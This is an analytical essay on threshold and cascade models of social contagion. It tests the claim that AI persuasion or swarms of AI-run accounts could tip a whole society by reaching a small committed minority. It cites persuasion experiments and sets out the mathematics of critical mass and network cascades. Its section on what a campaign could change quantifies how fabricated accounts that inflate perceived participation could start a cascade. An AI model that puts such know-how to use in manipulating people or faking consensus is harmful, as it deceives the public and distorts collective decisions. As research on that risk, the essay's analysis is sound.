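# Threshold and cascade models of social contagion and the risk of AI persuasion

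## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Threshold and cascade models describe how a behaviour spreads through a group when each person's choice depends on how many others have already adopted it. Researchers apply them to riots, strikes, voting, new products and changes of custom. The sociologist Granovetter presented the best-known version in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which shows that two crowds with almost identical members can end up doing opposite things. In one crowd, each person who acts prompts the next, while in the other the chain breaks early.

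Popular accounts have concluded from this kind of work that anyone who wants to change a society needs to change only a small part of it. Three figures circulate for how small that part can be.

The 10% figure comes from a computer simulation of people exchanging opinions. *Minority Rules* (2011), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's press release for the simulation, says that a belief held unshakeably by 10% of people "will always be adopted by the majority of the society". The 25% figure comes from an experiment in which the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues paid small online groups to agree on a name and then planted dissenters among them. Sloane wrote on the website of Centola's own school, in *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, that this tipping point "applies to any kind of movement or initiative". The 3.5% figure comes from the political scientist Erica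 Chenoweth's research on mass campaigns against governments, and is the share of a country's population that takes part at the peak. Robson (2019) told BBC readers in *The '3.5% rule'* that protests of this size "have never failed to bring about change". Chenoweth (2024) more cautiously calls the figure a descriptive statistic about past movements in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*.

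Discussions of automated manipulation took up the idea early. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola addressed whether a bot could stand in for a member of a determined minority: "In a space where people can't distinguish people from bots, yes." More recently, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warned that coordinated groups of AI-run accounts could fabricate the appearance of consensus and "may tip norms into action".

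Neither Centola nor Schroeder and colleagues set the reasoning out step by step. Written out in its strongest general form, it would go like this:

1. AI can change a small fraction of a population.
2. That fraction behaves like the minorities in tipping models.
3. The fraction exceeds the critical mass.
4. The behaviour at stake spreads by social reinforcement.
5. So the whole society changes.

The first four lines are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. If premises 2 to 4 hold, an influence campaign that changes 4% of a population could start something that reaches nearly everyone. Without them, the effect stops at that 4%, which may matter a good deal in a close election but is a different kind of danger.

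### A lecture that always overruns

One of Granovetter's examples is a boring lecture whose listeners want to leave but stay because too few others have left. A slightly extended version is enough to define all the terms in the argument. In this version, 100 students attend a weekly lecture that should end at five but always runs over. Nearly all of them would like to leave on time, and each decides whether to do so based on how many left at five the week before.

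A student's *threshold* is the share of others who must have left at five before that student will leave too. Two students with a train to catch have a threshold of zero. Someone who hopes for a reference from the lecturer may have a threshold of 80%. For Granovetter, the threshold is the point where the benefits of acting, as the person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Two equally bored students can therefore have very different thresholds because one of them is shy. The *threshold distribution*, written F(r), is the share of the group whose threshold is at or below r, so F(0.20) = 0.20 means that twenty of the hundred students are willing to leave once twenty have left.

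A *cascade* is a chain of adoptions in which each adoption meets the thresholds of further people. If a student needs to see only 2% of the hall leave, that student joins the two train-catchers the following week, and three leavers may be enough for someone else. Suppose that at first nobody has a threshold that low, so only the two train-catchers leave each week.

Suppose the hall could also settle into a different pattern, in which almost everyone leaves at five. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling found that one group may have several such stable states. He worked on these models at about the same time as Granovetter, and his applications included attendance at faculty seminars. The *tipping point* is the point past which a small further change moves a population to a different stable state. Suppose that point is twenty students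 in this hall. If nineteen leave at five one week, fewer leave the next, and eventually only the two train-catchers do. If twenty-one leave, more follow, until almost everyone leaves at five.

Now fifteen students agree to leave at five every week. They are a *committed minority*, people who always choose one alternative whatever others do. In the first week, they and the two students with trains leave, seventeen in all. That is below the tipping point, but the fifteen leave again the next week anyway. Last week's seventeen empty seats are enough to make eight more students leave too. That brings the total to twenty-five, which is past the tipping point, and the old custom collapses.

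*Critical mass* is the smallest committed minority that reliably overturns the established behaviour in a given setting. In this hall, the tipping point is twenty but the critical mass is fifteen or lower, because the tipping point counts everyone who is currently leaving, while the critical mass counts only those who would leave no matter what. Many writers treat the two as the same. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), for example, uses both "tipping point" and "critical mass" to name "a threshold value of adoption". The distinction matters for judging premise 3 because the two numbers can differ noticeably in the same group.

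A good speech, instead of a pact, could convince the same fifteen students to leave on time that week without changing their thresholds. A week later they would recall that only seventeen people had left, too few to meet their thresholds, and stay in their seats. Over the following weeks the number of leavers would fall back to two. These fifteen would be a *persuaded share*, meaning people whose view or behaviour an influence attempt has changed and who may change back. A better speech might lower their thresholds permanently, which would alter F(r), or turn some of them into a committed minority. Premise 2 is in effect a claim about which of these results AI influence produces.

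A manipulator could also change what the students see instead of targeting their opinions. Suppose one student invents thirty accounts in the course chat and has each of them report leaving at five. The true number of leavers stays the same, but this raises the *perceived share*, the share of adopters a person believes exists, and people act on what they believe about others. Schroeder and colleagues mean this route when they write about synthetic consensus. Premise 1 should be read differently as a result, because the "fraction" may consist partly of people who do not exist.

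Staying until the lecturer stops is a *convention*, a behaviour people follow because they expect others to follow it. If everyone expected everyone else to leave at five, that expectation would sustain itself just as well. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give other everyday examples, such as which side of a crowded pavement to walk on, whether to greet with a handshake or a bow, and whether co-authors use British or American spelling. It matters little which option a group picks, as long as its members pick the same one.

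The remaining two terms, simple and complex contagion, describe how things spread from person to person. In *simple contagion*, one contact with an adopter can be enough. A student can learn from one classmate's message that next week's lecture has moved to another room. In *complex contagion*, a person needs reinforcement from several adopters. Most students would want to see several others walk out in front of the lecturer before doing it themselves. Centola and Macy (2007) named this second kind in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. Centola later told Undark, a science magazine, that for a complex behaviour to spread "we need more than awareness". Whether a contagion is simple or complex depends on the person as well as on what is spreading. Granovetter noted that some people repeat a rumour after hearing it once while others want to hear it from a second source, so the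 same rumour can be a simple contagion for the first group and a complex one for the second. Premise 4 is that the behaviour an AI campaign aims to produce spreads by complex contagion.

### Attitude, behaviour and norm

"Society changes" can mean at least three things: a change in private attitudes, in public behaviour or in shared norms. In the lecture hall, a student's private attitude is the wish to be gone by five, and the public behaviour is staying or leaving. The shared norm is the common understanding that one stays, backed by some penalty for those who don't, such as a pointed remark from the lecturer. Ye and Zino use this penalty to distinguish norms from conventions. A group often enforces a norm by punishing those who deviate, whereas a convention holds because people gain from coordinating. They model the two together because the value of both depends on wide adoption.

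The three can diverge completely. In the hall as described, almost everyone's attitude favours leaving, but almost nobody leaves. Granovetter thought threshold models were especially useful for such cases, where average preferences strongly favour an action that still does not happen. The hall can also empty without anyone's opinion of the lecture changing. For this reason, Granovetter called it "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

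Tipping models mostly concern behaviour and norms. Granovetter's model takes people's preferences as given and deliberately leaves aside how they formed, so persuasion is outside the model, though it may shift the threshold distribution beforehand. In Centola's experiment, participants chose names for pictures of faces and earned money for matching one another, a choice far removed from any deeply held attitude. Sloane's account of that study says that underlying beliefs are hard to shift, but that a committed minority can change which behaviours people regard as acceptable. The 3.5% figure counts people who turned out, whatever they and the people at home believed, so it is largely about *mobilisation*, getting people who already agree to act. The 10% simulation is the exception, at least in name, because its simulated people pass on opinions, but they adopt a new opinion simply after hearing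 it from two others in a row, without weighing reasons.

According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, most studies of AI persuasion had measured attitudes, by testing whether people reported more agreement with a statement after a short interaction. Changing such an answer has almost no downside for a participant. Walking out of the lecture, joining a strike or defying a norm has a larger downside, which a person's threshold summarises. Anyone who uses a number from a persuasion experiment in a tipping model therefore has to say how the change in attitude becomes a change in behaviour that other people can see.

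### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 rests on experiments that measure how many people an AI system changes, by how much, and for how long. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in thousands of conversations. They measured behaviour as well as attitudes, and found that the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot in conditions closer to ordinary use, where it argued against its user's view whenever the topic came up by itself. This had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. The two studies answer different questions, and premise 1 depends on both how strongly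 AI can move a person who sits down to talk with it and how many people it would reach in that way outside an experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results have not so far carried over to the world outside the laboratory.

Testing premise 2 requires evidence about whether people persuaded by an AI system keep their new position when those around them disagree, and whether they pass it on. The 2024 review proposed transmission-chain studies, in which one participant's output becomes the next participant's input, to find out whether the targets of AI persuasion go on to influence others. Fake accounts and AI agents need separate evidence because an operator can instruct them never to switch. In that respect they fit the definition of a committed minority better than most people do. Researchers at City St George's, University of London,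 found that small committed groups of AI agents can tip a larger group of agents to a new naming convention, though this result may not apply to human voters.

Premise 3 compares two numbers, which must refer to the same behaviour in the same population. One is the share of people whom AI has changed in the way premise 2 requires. The other is the critical mass, which experimenters can measure in small groups and historians and social scientists have tried to estimate from real movements. Sloane reports that such estimates ranged from 10% to 40% before Centola's experiment. Even the lowest popular figure, 3.5%, is a large number of people. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) puts it at nearly 12 million in the United States.

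Studies of social networks bear on premise 4 because they can show whether people adopt a behaviour after one exposure or only after several, and whether it spreads through close-knit groups or along the looser ties by which news travels. Historical records of sudden change are harder to use. Footbinding lasted for centuries in rural China despite official attempts to abolish it, then disappeared within about thirty years, a pattern that Ye and Zino present as typical of norms. A cascade would produce this pattern, but an outside cause that acts on everyone at once can also produce a fast change. Ye and Zino mention a possible outside cause for a smaller change, the recent return from "sólo" to "solo" in written Spanish, which is that the unaccented spelling is easier to type on American keyboards. To distinguish a cascade from an outside cause, a researcher needs to know who adopted the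 behaviour, when, and what they had seen others do beforehand.

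## How the spread of individual thresholds decides whether a cascade runs

Granovetter's main example was a riot among 100 people milling around in a square. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each value. (In a group of 100, a threshold is the same number whether it counts people or percentages.) The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one rioter and joins in. There are then two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

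If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window. But everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

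A group with a lower average threshold can even produce a smaller cascade. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which every member has a threshold of 1. These people are far more willing to act than Granovetter's crowd, but nobody will go first, so nobody acts. A cascade needs some people with very low thresholds to start it and enough people at each higher threshold to keep it going.

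The cascade in Granovetter's evenly spaced example is fragile, as he pointed out. Suppose a large city has exactly this mix of thresholds, and crowds of 100 form in it at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain no instigator, and roughly another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of all crowds end with one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's mix exactly. Two identical cities could therefore have different histories through luck alone. Chance also makes repeated attempts matter. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, ten gatherings have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. The same arithmetic would apply to an influence campaign that could easily try many separate groups.

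### The rule and its resting points

The domino story is one case of a general rule. Let r(t) be the share of the group taking part in round t. In the next round, everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) takes part, and F gives the size of that group by definition:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of people are rioting now, the share rioting next is the share with thresholds of 60% or less. Participation stops changing at a fixed point, where the share rioting, r, equals F(r), the share with thresholds of r or less.

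Schelling popularized the critical-mass diagram, which depicts this rule. The horizontal axis shows how many people are expected to take part, and the curve F shows how many would take part given that expectation. A diagonal line marks where the two numbers are equal, so each point where the curve crosses it is a fixed point. Participation grows where the curve lies above the diagonal, because more people want to take part than currently do, and shrinks where the curve lies below it. A group with several stable states has several crossings. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts that Granovetter started from nobody acting and asked which crossing the group would reach first, which is how he noticed that a slight change in the group could move that crossing a long way.

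Whether a fixed point is stable depends on the slope of the curve there, F'(r), which is the number of further people one extra participant would bring in next round. If participation is above the fixed point by a small amount d, one round later it will be above it by about F'(r) × d. If F'(r) is below 1, this gap shrinks away over successive rounds and the fixed point is stable. If F'(r) is above 1, the gap grows and the fixed point is a tipping point.

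*Threshold Models* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 60%. In this range F(r) = 2(r − 0.10), which has a slope of 2. The fixed points are 0%, 20% and 100%, and 20% is the tipping point. If 25% take part at first, participation rises to 30%, 40%, 60% and then 100% in the following rounds. If 15% take part at first, it falls to 10% and then to zero. The slope of F is zero at both 0% and 100%, so a group that reaches either point stays there.

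Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial. Granovetter also gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and changed only the spread, measured by the standard deviation. As the standard deviation increases from zero, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. With still more spread, it declines slowly towards 50, because eventually half the thresholds lie below zero and the other half above 100.

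In the diagram, a wider spread lifts the left-hand end of the curve because it puts more people at very low thresholds. Below the critical spread, the curve crosses the diagonal three times, and participation starting from zero stops at the lowest crossing. As the curve lifts, the lowest crossing and the tipping point above it move together until the curve only just touches the diagonal, where F(r) = r and F'(r) = 1. Solving those two equations for a mean of 25 gives a standard deviation of 12.2 and participation of 6.2%, which agrees with Granovetter's graph. If the curve lifts any further, the two lower crossings disappear and participation jumps to the one near the top. The jump has a purely geometrical cause, although Granovetter could find no sociological reason why such a small change should have such a large effect.

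More recent simulations show the same sensitivity to spread. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) models 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt a technology, with an average threshold of 70%. Modestly lowering the average raised the chance of a cascade from 20% to 36%. Widening the spread without changing the average raised it to 99%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the second change altered the distribution much more than the first, but it shows that a high average threshold offers little protection if a few members of the group have low ones.

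### Adding a committed minority

Nobody in the basic model is committed in the sense used here, although a person with a threshold of zero behaves in the same way. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, divide the population into people who certainly act, people who act if enough others do, and people who never act. If the last group is empty and the committed minority is a share c of the population, the fixed points satisfy

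r = c + (1−c)F(r)

The committed people all take part, and everyone else, a share of 1−c, takes part if participation reaches their threshold. This version assumes the committed people come from all parts of the threshold distribution, as they would if a campaign converted people at random.

How many participants does a campaign gain for each person it commits? Suppose c rises by a small amount dc and participation changes by dr as a result. The new recruits add (1−F)dc, since a share F of them would have taken part anyway. The rise in participation then meets the thresholds of others, which adds (1−c)F'dr. So

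dr = (1−F)dc + (1−c)F'dr

and collecting the dr terms gives the amplification factor:

dr/dc = (1−F) / (1 − (1−c)F')

The quantity k = (1−c)F' is the number of further people that one new participant brings in directly. Those people bring in k² more, who bring in k³, so each recruit adds 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1−k) participants in total. If hardly anyone has a threshold near the current level of participation, k is close to zero and a campaign gains about one participant per recruit. As k approaches 1, each participant brings in almost one more and the total grows without limit. When k reaches 1, the curve touches the diagonal and the low fixed point disappears.

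In a population with normally distributed thresholds, a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, fewer than 1% take part when there is no committed minority, and the amplification factor is about 1.3. The factor rises to 1.6 when the committed share c is 2%, 2.3 at 3%, 3.8 at 3.5% and about 9 at 3.7%. Someone who measured only the effect of the first few recruits would have little reason to expect how sharply the factor rises.

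To find the critical value of c, two conditions have to hold together: r = c + (1−c)F(r), because this is a fixed point, and (1−c)F'(r) = 1, because it is about to vanish. The first can be rewritten as 1−c = (1−r)/(1−F(r)). Putting that into the second leaves one equation with one unknown:

(1−r)F'(r) = 1 − F(r)

For a mean of 25%, the relevant solution is r = 8.60%, where F(r) = 5.05% and F'(r) = 1.039. Both sides are then about 0.95. The critical c is 1 − 0.9140/0.9495, or 3.7%. The same steps for higher means give the other rows below. The last column gives the tipping point without a committed minority, which is the middle solution of r = F(r).

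| Mean threshold | r just before the jump | F(r) there | Critical c | Tipping point with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| 40% | 24.7% | 6.3% | 19.6% | 36.6% |
| 50% | 35.7% | 7.6% | 30.4% | 50.0% |

In all three populations, participation rises to almost 100% once c passes its critical value. A campaign that commits 4% of people would therefore win nearly everyone in the first population, but almost nobody beyond that 4% in the second and third.

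The critical values in the table depend entirely on the means chosen for the example, so the first row doesn't support the 3.5% figure, and the other two don't support 25% by falling on either side of it. A mean of 30% would have given a critical value of 9.0%. The model shows that a given population can have a critical mass and how to calculate it from F, but it doesn't imply a single tipping fraction for all populations. Wiedermann and colleagues found a jump at between 15% and 22% in one analysis of their model, which they describe as consistent with the 21% to 25% they take from Centola's experiment. That agreement is weak evidence, because the jump in their simulations came at about 5% when people needed only a fifth of their contacts to act before joining in.

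People who will never join can also change the result. If 20% of the first population always refuse and the other 80% keep the same thresholds, the critical c rises from 3.7% to 5.0%, and even a successful cascade stops at 80%. The campaign that commits 4% now ends with about 6% taking part.

The last two columns of the table quantify the difference between a committed minority and a persuaded share, which premise 2 depends on. In the first population, a committed 3.7% is enough to set off a cascade, but a one-off push from people who then return to their old thresholds has to raise participation above 14.4%. A campaign that reached 8% of this population would therefore succeed only if its converts stayed converted.

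A cascade that eventually runs may look like a failure for a long time. With a mean threshold of 25% and a committed 4%, participation starting from zero reaches 8% after six rounds and takes seven more to reach 10%. It then speeds up, rising from 17% in round 19 to 99% in round 22. During the slow stretch, the curve is just above the diagonal, so each round adds very little.

### Three things a campaign could change

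An influence campaign could target three parts of the equation: the committed share c, the distribution of thresholds F, and the participation r that people believe they see.

The amplification factor applies only to a rise in c, so a campaign that persuades without creating commitment should not borrow it.

Changing F means making people more willing to join, but still only if others do. Because a threshold depends on costs and benefits, argument is only one way to change it. Granovetter's example of a change in costs is the arrival of a large police force, which would raise most people's riot thresholds but might lower those of people who came for a confrontation. In the population with a mean threshold of 25%, lowering everyone's threshold by 3.6 points would start a cascade without a committed minority. Increasing the standard deviation from 10 to 12.2 points would also start one, even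 if the mean stayed the same. A campaign that made some people more willing to join and others equally less willing could therefore succeed even though a survey of average willingness would find no change.

A campaign can also alter F by changing who belongs to the group. *Threshold Models* describes a case in which two thirds of a group take part and an eighth never would. Removing that eighth raises participation to 100%. The original participants now make up 76% of the smaller group, and the remaining members join as participation reaches their thresholds. Removing the people most ready to act can instead end participation, and its notes suggest that the Soviet Union exiled dissidents to Siberia for a similar reason.

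The third route changes how much participation people perceive, leaving commitments and thresholds alone. If everyone overestimates participation by b, the rule becomes r(t+1) = F(r(t) + b), the same equation that results from lowering every threshold by b. In the 25% population, making everyone believe that participation is 3.6 points higher than it is would therefore be enough to start a cascade. The necessary exaggeration is 18.6 points when the mean threshold is 40%, and 28.6 points when it is 50%. People can also underestimate participation, as when those who have adopted a behaviour hide it, so an honest disclosure could start a cascade too. However, exaggerating participation could also keep some people from joining. Granovetter mentions cautious people who might join a riot at 50% participation and leave at 90%, fearing that so large a riot would bring reprisals.

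All three interventions can have effects that outlast them. Once nearly everyone in the 25% population is taking part, the real participants are enough to meet one another's thresholds, and the committed minority or the false impression is no longer needed. Participation would have to fall below 14.4% before the old state returned. Wiedermann and colleagues also find this lasting effect, called hysteresis, in their model. If the intervention ends before the jump, participation drifts back to where it began. A short intervention can therefore have almost no lasting effect or cause a permanent change, and its size alone does not determine which.

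### When people do not follow their thresholds exactly

So far, each person has stayed out until their threshold is met and then joined for certain. Real people hesitate, misjudge the crowd or act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko found that, counterintuitively, such randomness makes collective behaviour easier to predict near Granovetter's critical point.

They replaced the switch with a probability. If T is a person's threshold and L is the percentage who took part in the last round, the person takes part now with probability

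p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T−L)))

where m sets how closely people follow their thresholds. With m = 0.2, someone whose threshold has just been met joins half the time, someone five points short joins 27% of the time and someone twenty points short joins about 2% of the time. Averaged over all levels, people depart from their thresholds 3% of the time. Participants can also drop out again, since otherwise everybody would eventually join by accident.

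Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 random groups of 100 people from a population matching Granovetter's critical case, with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people always acted once participation reached their threshold and never before, a quarter of the groups reached almost full participation. The rest failed because of small random differences in who was in each group. With m = 0.2, which allowed some chance actions, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds because those actions carried the cascades across gaps in the thresholds that would otherwise have stopped them.

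A short calculation suggests why. In a large group, randomness in individual decisions has the same average effect as a wider spread of thresholds. With m = 0.2, it is equivalent to extra variation with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Combining that with the thresholds' own standard deviation of 12.2 gives about 15.2, well past the value at which Granovetter's outcome jumps to nearly 100. Randomness therefore moves the critical region, and Macy and Evtushenko found a second one among groups with less interest in acting, whose cascades would otherwise fail for lack of instigators. In these groups, a few people acting out of character sometimes start a cascade, so success becomes possible but hard to predict.

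Randomness helped more in larger groups. In groups of ten it helped only slightly, because there were few people to act by chance and the gaps between thresholds were wide. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation within about ten rounds. Without individual randomness, larger populations are not necessarily more predictable. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) finds that near some transitions in Granovetter's model, nominally identical populations end up at one of two very different levels of participation, however large they are.

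In the simulations, errors never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. Macy and Evtushenko infer that when a movement unexpectedly fails, the reason is more likely to be who was in the group, and when one unexpectedly succeeds, the reason is more likely to be that someone acted unexpectedly. They offer the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union as possible examples of unexpected success, but their evidence comes entirely from simulation. The result also depends on people reconsidering many times, with a fresh chance to act on impulse each time, so it would apply better to a habit that people revisit every week than to a single vote.

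### Why the distribution is hard to know beforehand

Predicting the effect of a campaign requires knowing F, and small errors in F matter. Suppose researchers estimate a population's mean threshold at 25%, give or take five points, and know that the standard deviation is exactly 10 points. If the true mean is 30%, the critical c is 9.0%. If it is 20%, the population would tip without any committed minority.

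Current behaviour is little help in predicting whether a cascade will run. Before any campaign, participation is below 1% in all three populations in the table, yet one needs a committed minority eight times as large as another does. A failed campaign reveals F only up to the level of participation it reached. If participation never passed 10%, for example, the campaign doesn't show how many people would have joined at 30%.

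Asking people about themselves has its own problems. Granovetter stressed that a person's threshold depends on the situation and can differ from one riot to the next. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025) reports an experiment that partly supports this, since the product on offer affected people's adoption thresholds more than their measured personal traits did.

Researchers can try to reconstruct thresholds afterwards from the order in which people adopted. A woman who took up family planning after 30% of her village had done so would get a threshold of 30%. Granovetter conceded that using these thresholds to explain adoption in the same village is circular, but they might allow predictions about another village. He reported a test by David Dozier, who had the month of first adoption for women in 23 Korean villages between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages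 to work out how thresholds related to the women's characteristics, then predicted the outcome in the other five by applying the rule r(t+1) = F(r(t)). When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, the predictions were far better, and many were almost perfect. This is encouraging, but it was not a real forecast because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the adoptions.

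*Threshold Models of Social Influence* (Watts and Dodds, 2009) reports another success after the fact. In a reanalysis of how hybrid corn spread among American farmers, a threshold model fitted the data better than an infection model. But Watts and Dodds also say that experiments on how individuals respond to others are extremely difficult, and that formal models lack realistic psychological assumptions. It is much easier to fit a finished adoption curve well than to estimate the threshold distribution F for a behaviour that has not yet spread.

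Wiedermann and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure individual thresholds without first making assumptions about how people influence one another. In their simulations, everyone who was open to acting needed the same share of their own contacts to act first, but their thresholds varied widely when measured as a share of the whole population. Someone may therefore join late because they are further from the people who joined first, not because they are more reluctant.

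## How network structure helps or blocks a spreading behaviour

Everyone in Granovetter's crowd can see everyone else, but in most settings people see only their own contacts, such as friends, colleagues or the accounts they follow. Someone with a threshold of 20% will act once a fifth of their contacts have acted, even if almost nobody else in the country has. So the outcome depends on who is connected to whom as well as on the threshold distribution.

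### When one person can start a cascade

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each person a random set of contacts and a threshold, which is the share of those contacts who must adopt before the person does. Adoption is permanent. At the start there are so few adopters that nobody is likely to know two of them. A person with k contacts who knows one adopter will adopt only if their threshold is 1/k or lower. Watts calls people with a threshold this low vulnerable. Someone with a threshold of 18% is vulnerable if they have five contacts, because one in five is 20%, but not if they have six, because one in six is about 17%.

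The behaviour can spread widely only if vulnerable people are well enough connected to one another. To check this, suppose p_k is the share of people with k contacts and z is the average number of contacts, and follow a random tie from an adopter to the person at the other end. People with many contacts are at the end of more ties, so the chance that this person has k contacts is kp_k/z. The chance that they are vulnerable is F(1/k). If they adopt, they expose their k−1 other contacts. Multiplying these together and adding up over all values of k gives

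κ = (1/z) Σ k(k−1) p_k F(1/k)

which is the average number of new exposures that one exposure leads to. A single adopter can start a very large cascade only if κ is above 1, or equivalently if the sum is larger than z. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the same condition by asking when the state with no adopters becomes unstable, which is the slope test from the all-seeing crowd applied to a network.

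The table gives κ for a population in which everyone has a threshold of 18% and ties form at random.

| Average number of contacts | People with five contacts or fewer | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.10 |

Cascades are possible when people have between about 1 and 5.8 contacts on average. In a sparser network, almost anyone with an adopting contact would adopt, but the population is split into small groups with no ties between them. In a denser network, most people have too many contacts for one adopter to tip them. When the average is six, 45% of people have few enough contacts for one adopter to tip them, but that also leaves them few people to pass the behaviour on to.

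Near the sparse limit, Watts found that small shocks set off cascades of all sizes, with small ones the most common. Near the dense limit, nearly every shock died out at once, but one in 1,000 trials spread to almost the whole network. At that rate, 500 small shocks would have about a 61% chance of producing no large cascade. The rare cascade becomes so large because, as it grows, people have several contacts who have adopted, which is enough to make many people adopt who were not vulnerable at the start.

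*Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) shows that whether a dense network blocks cascades depends on how many people have thresholds near zero. If thresholds are evenly spread between 0% and 50%, doubling everyone's contacts halves the chance that one adopter can tip a given person, but it also doubles the number of people each new adopter exposes. The two effects cancel, so κ settles at about 2 however dense the network becomes. If thresholds are evenly spread between 0% and 100%, κ settles at 1, the same borderline case as Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd. Extra ties make cascades easier when more people have thresholds near zero than an even spread would give, and eventually stop them when fewer do.

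All of this assumes a tiny starting group. *Complex Contagions and hybrid phase transitions in unclustered and clustered random networks* (2015) confirms Watts's condition for vanishingly small groups placed at random, but finds that larger groups can set off a different kind of abrupt jump in adoption. In the simulations of *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009), large cascades occurred where Watts's formula rules them out, because two adopters sometimes tipped a shared contact whom neither could have tipped alone. If an influence campaign changes 4% of a population, the starting group is no longer tiny in this sense, since someone with 50 contacts would know two converts on average. Such a campaign might therefore set off a large cascade even if κ is below 1 and a lone adopter would fail to do so.

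### Long ties and wide bridges

Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances spread things further than close friends do, because acquaintances link groups that otherwise have no contact. Centola and Macy call these links long ties. They accept the argument for news and disease but show that it can fail for behaviour that needs reinforcement.

Suppose 100 people stand in a circle, numbered 0 to 99, and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Persons 99 and 0 have adopted a behaviour. If one adopting contact is enough for someone to adopt it, the behaviour moves two places in each direction every round and reaches everyone in 25 rounds. If person 0 instead starts with a tie to person 50, on the far side of the circle, in place of the tie to person 1, the behaviour also spreads from there and reaches everyone in 13 rounds.

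If people need two adopting contacts, the behaviour moves only one place in each direction per round and takes 49 rounds on the original circle. After the same change of tie, person 50 has only one adopting contact and does not adopt yet. Person 1 has lost one of two adopting contacts, and person 2 has only one, so the spread stops on that side. The behaviour must travel almost all the way round in the other direction, which takes 96 rounds. Moving the tie therefore nearly doubles the time for the complex contagion, although it halved the time for the simple one. If person 0 had kept the old tie and added the new one, the complex contagion would still have taken 49 rounds.

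A behaviour that needs two adopters can cross the circle only if three ties land close together. Two of them give one person on the far side two adopting contacts. The third gives a neighbour of that person one adopting contact, and the new adopter is the neighbour's second. Centola and Macy call such a set of ties a wide bridge. If each person needs *a* adopting contacts, the bridge must contain *a*(*a*+1)/2 ties, which is six for three adopters and ten for four. Overlapping groups of friends routinely create wide bridges, but random long ties rarely land close enough together to form one.

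In their simulations of larger networks, long ties did less harm than the example suggests. In a population of 40,000 people with eight contacts each, a behaviour that needed two adopters among a person's contacts reached nearly everyone as long as no more than about 10% of ties were random. Above that, it hardly spread. For a behaviour that needed three adopters, the limit was about 3%. Below these limits, a moderate number of random ties sped up the spread because enough local structure remained to sustain it.

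Whether a behaviour counts as complex can also depend on how many contacts people have. If someone adopts only after an eighth of their contacts have, they need one adopter among eight contacts but six among 48. Centola and Macy point out that a threshold is a share of contacts, rather than a fixed number, when non-adopters also exert pressure. For example, neighbours who drop litter weaken the resolve of those who don't. For a rumour, the number of people who repeat it may matter, but not the number who never mention it.

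### Two experiments on reinforcement

Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) did so by building networks and then placing participants in them. The 1,528 participants came from health websites, and each received six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not talk to their buddies, but they received an email when a buddy registered for a health forum open only to people in the study.

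Centola randomly assigned participants to either a clustered network, in which buddies tended to have other buddies in common, or a random one, in which they did not. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies. Centola ran six such pairs, with 98 to 144 people in each network, started each network from one randomly chosen person and watched for three weeks. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one. A third email had a smaller effect, and Centola detected no effect from further emails.

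Reinforcement was also associated with lasting interest. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email ever came back to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. This comparison is weaker than the main one, since people who waited for a second email may have differed from those who didn't.

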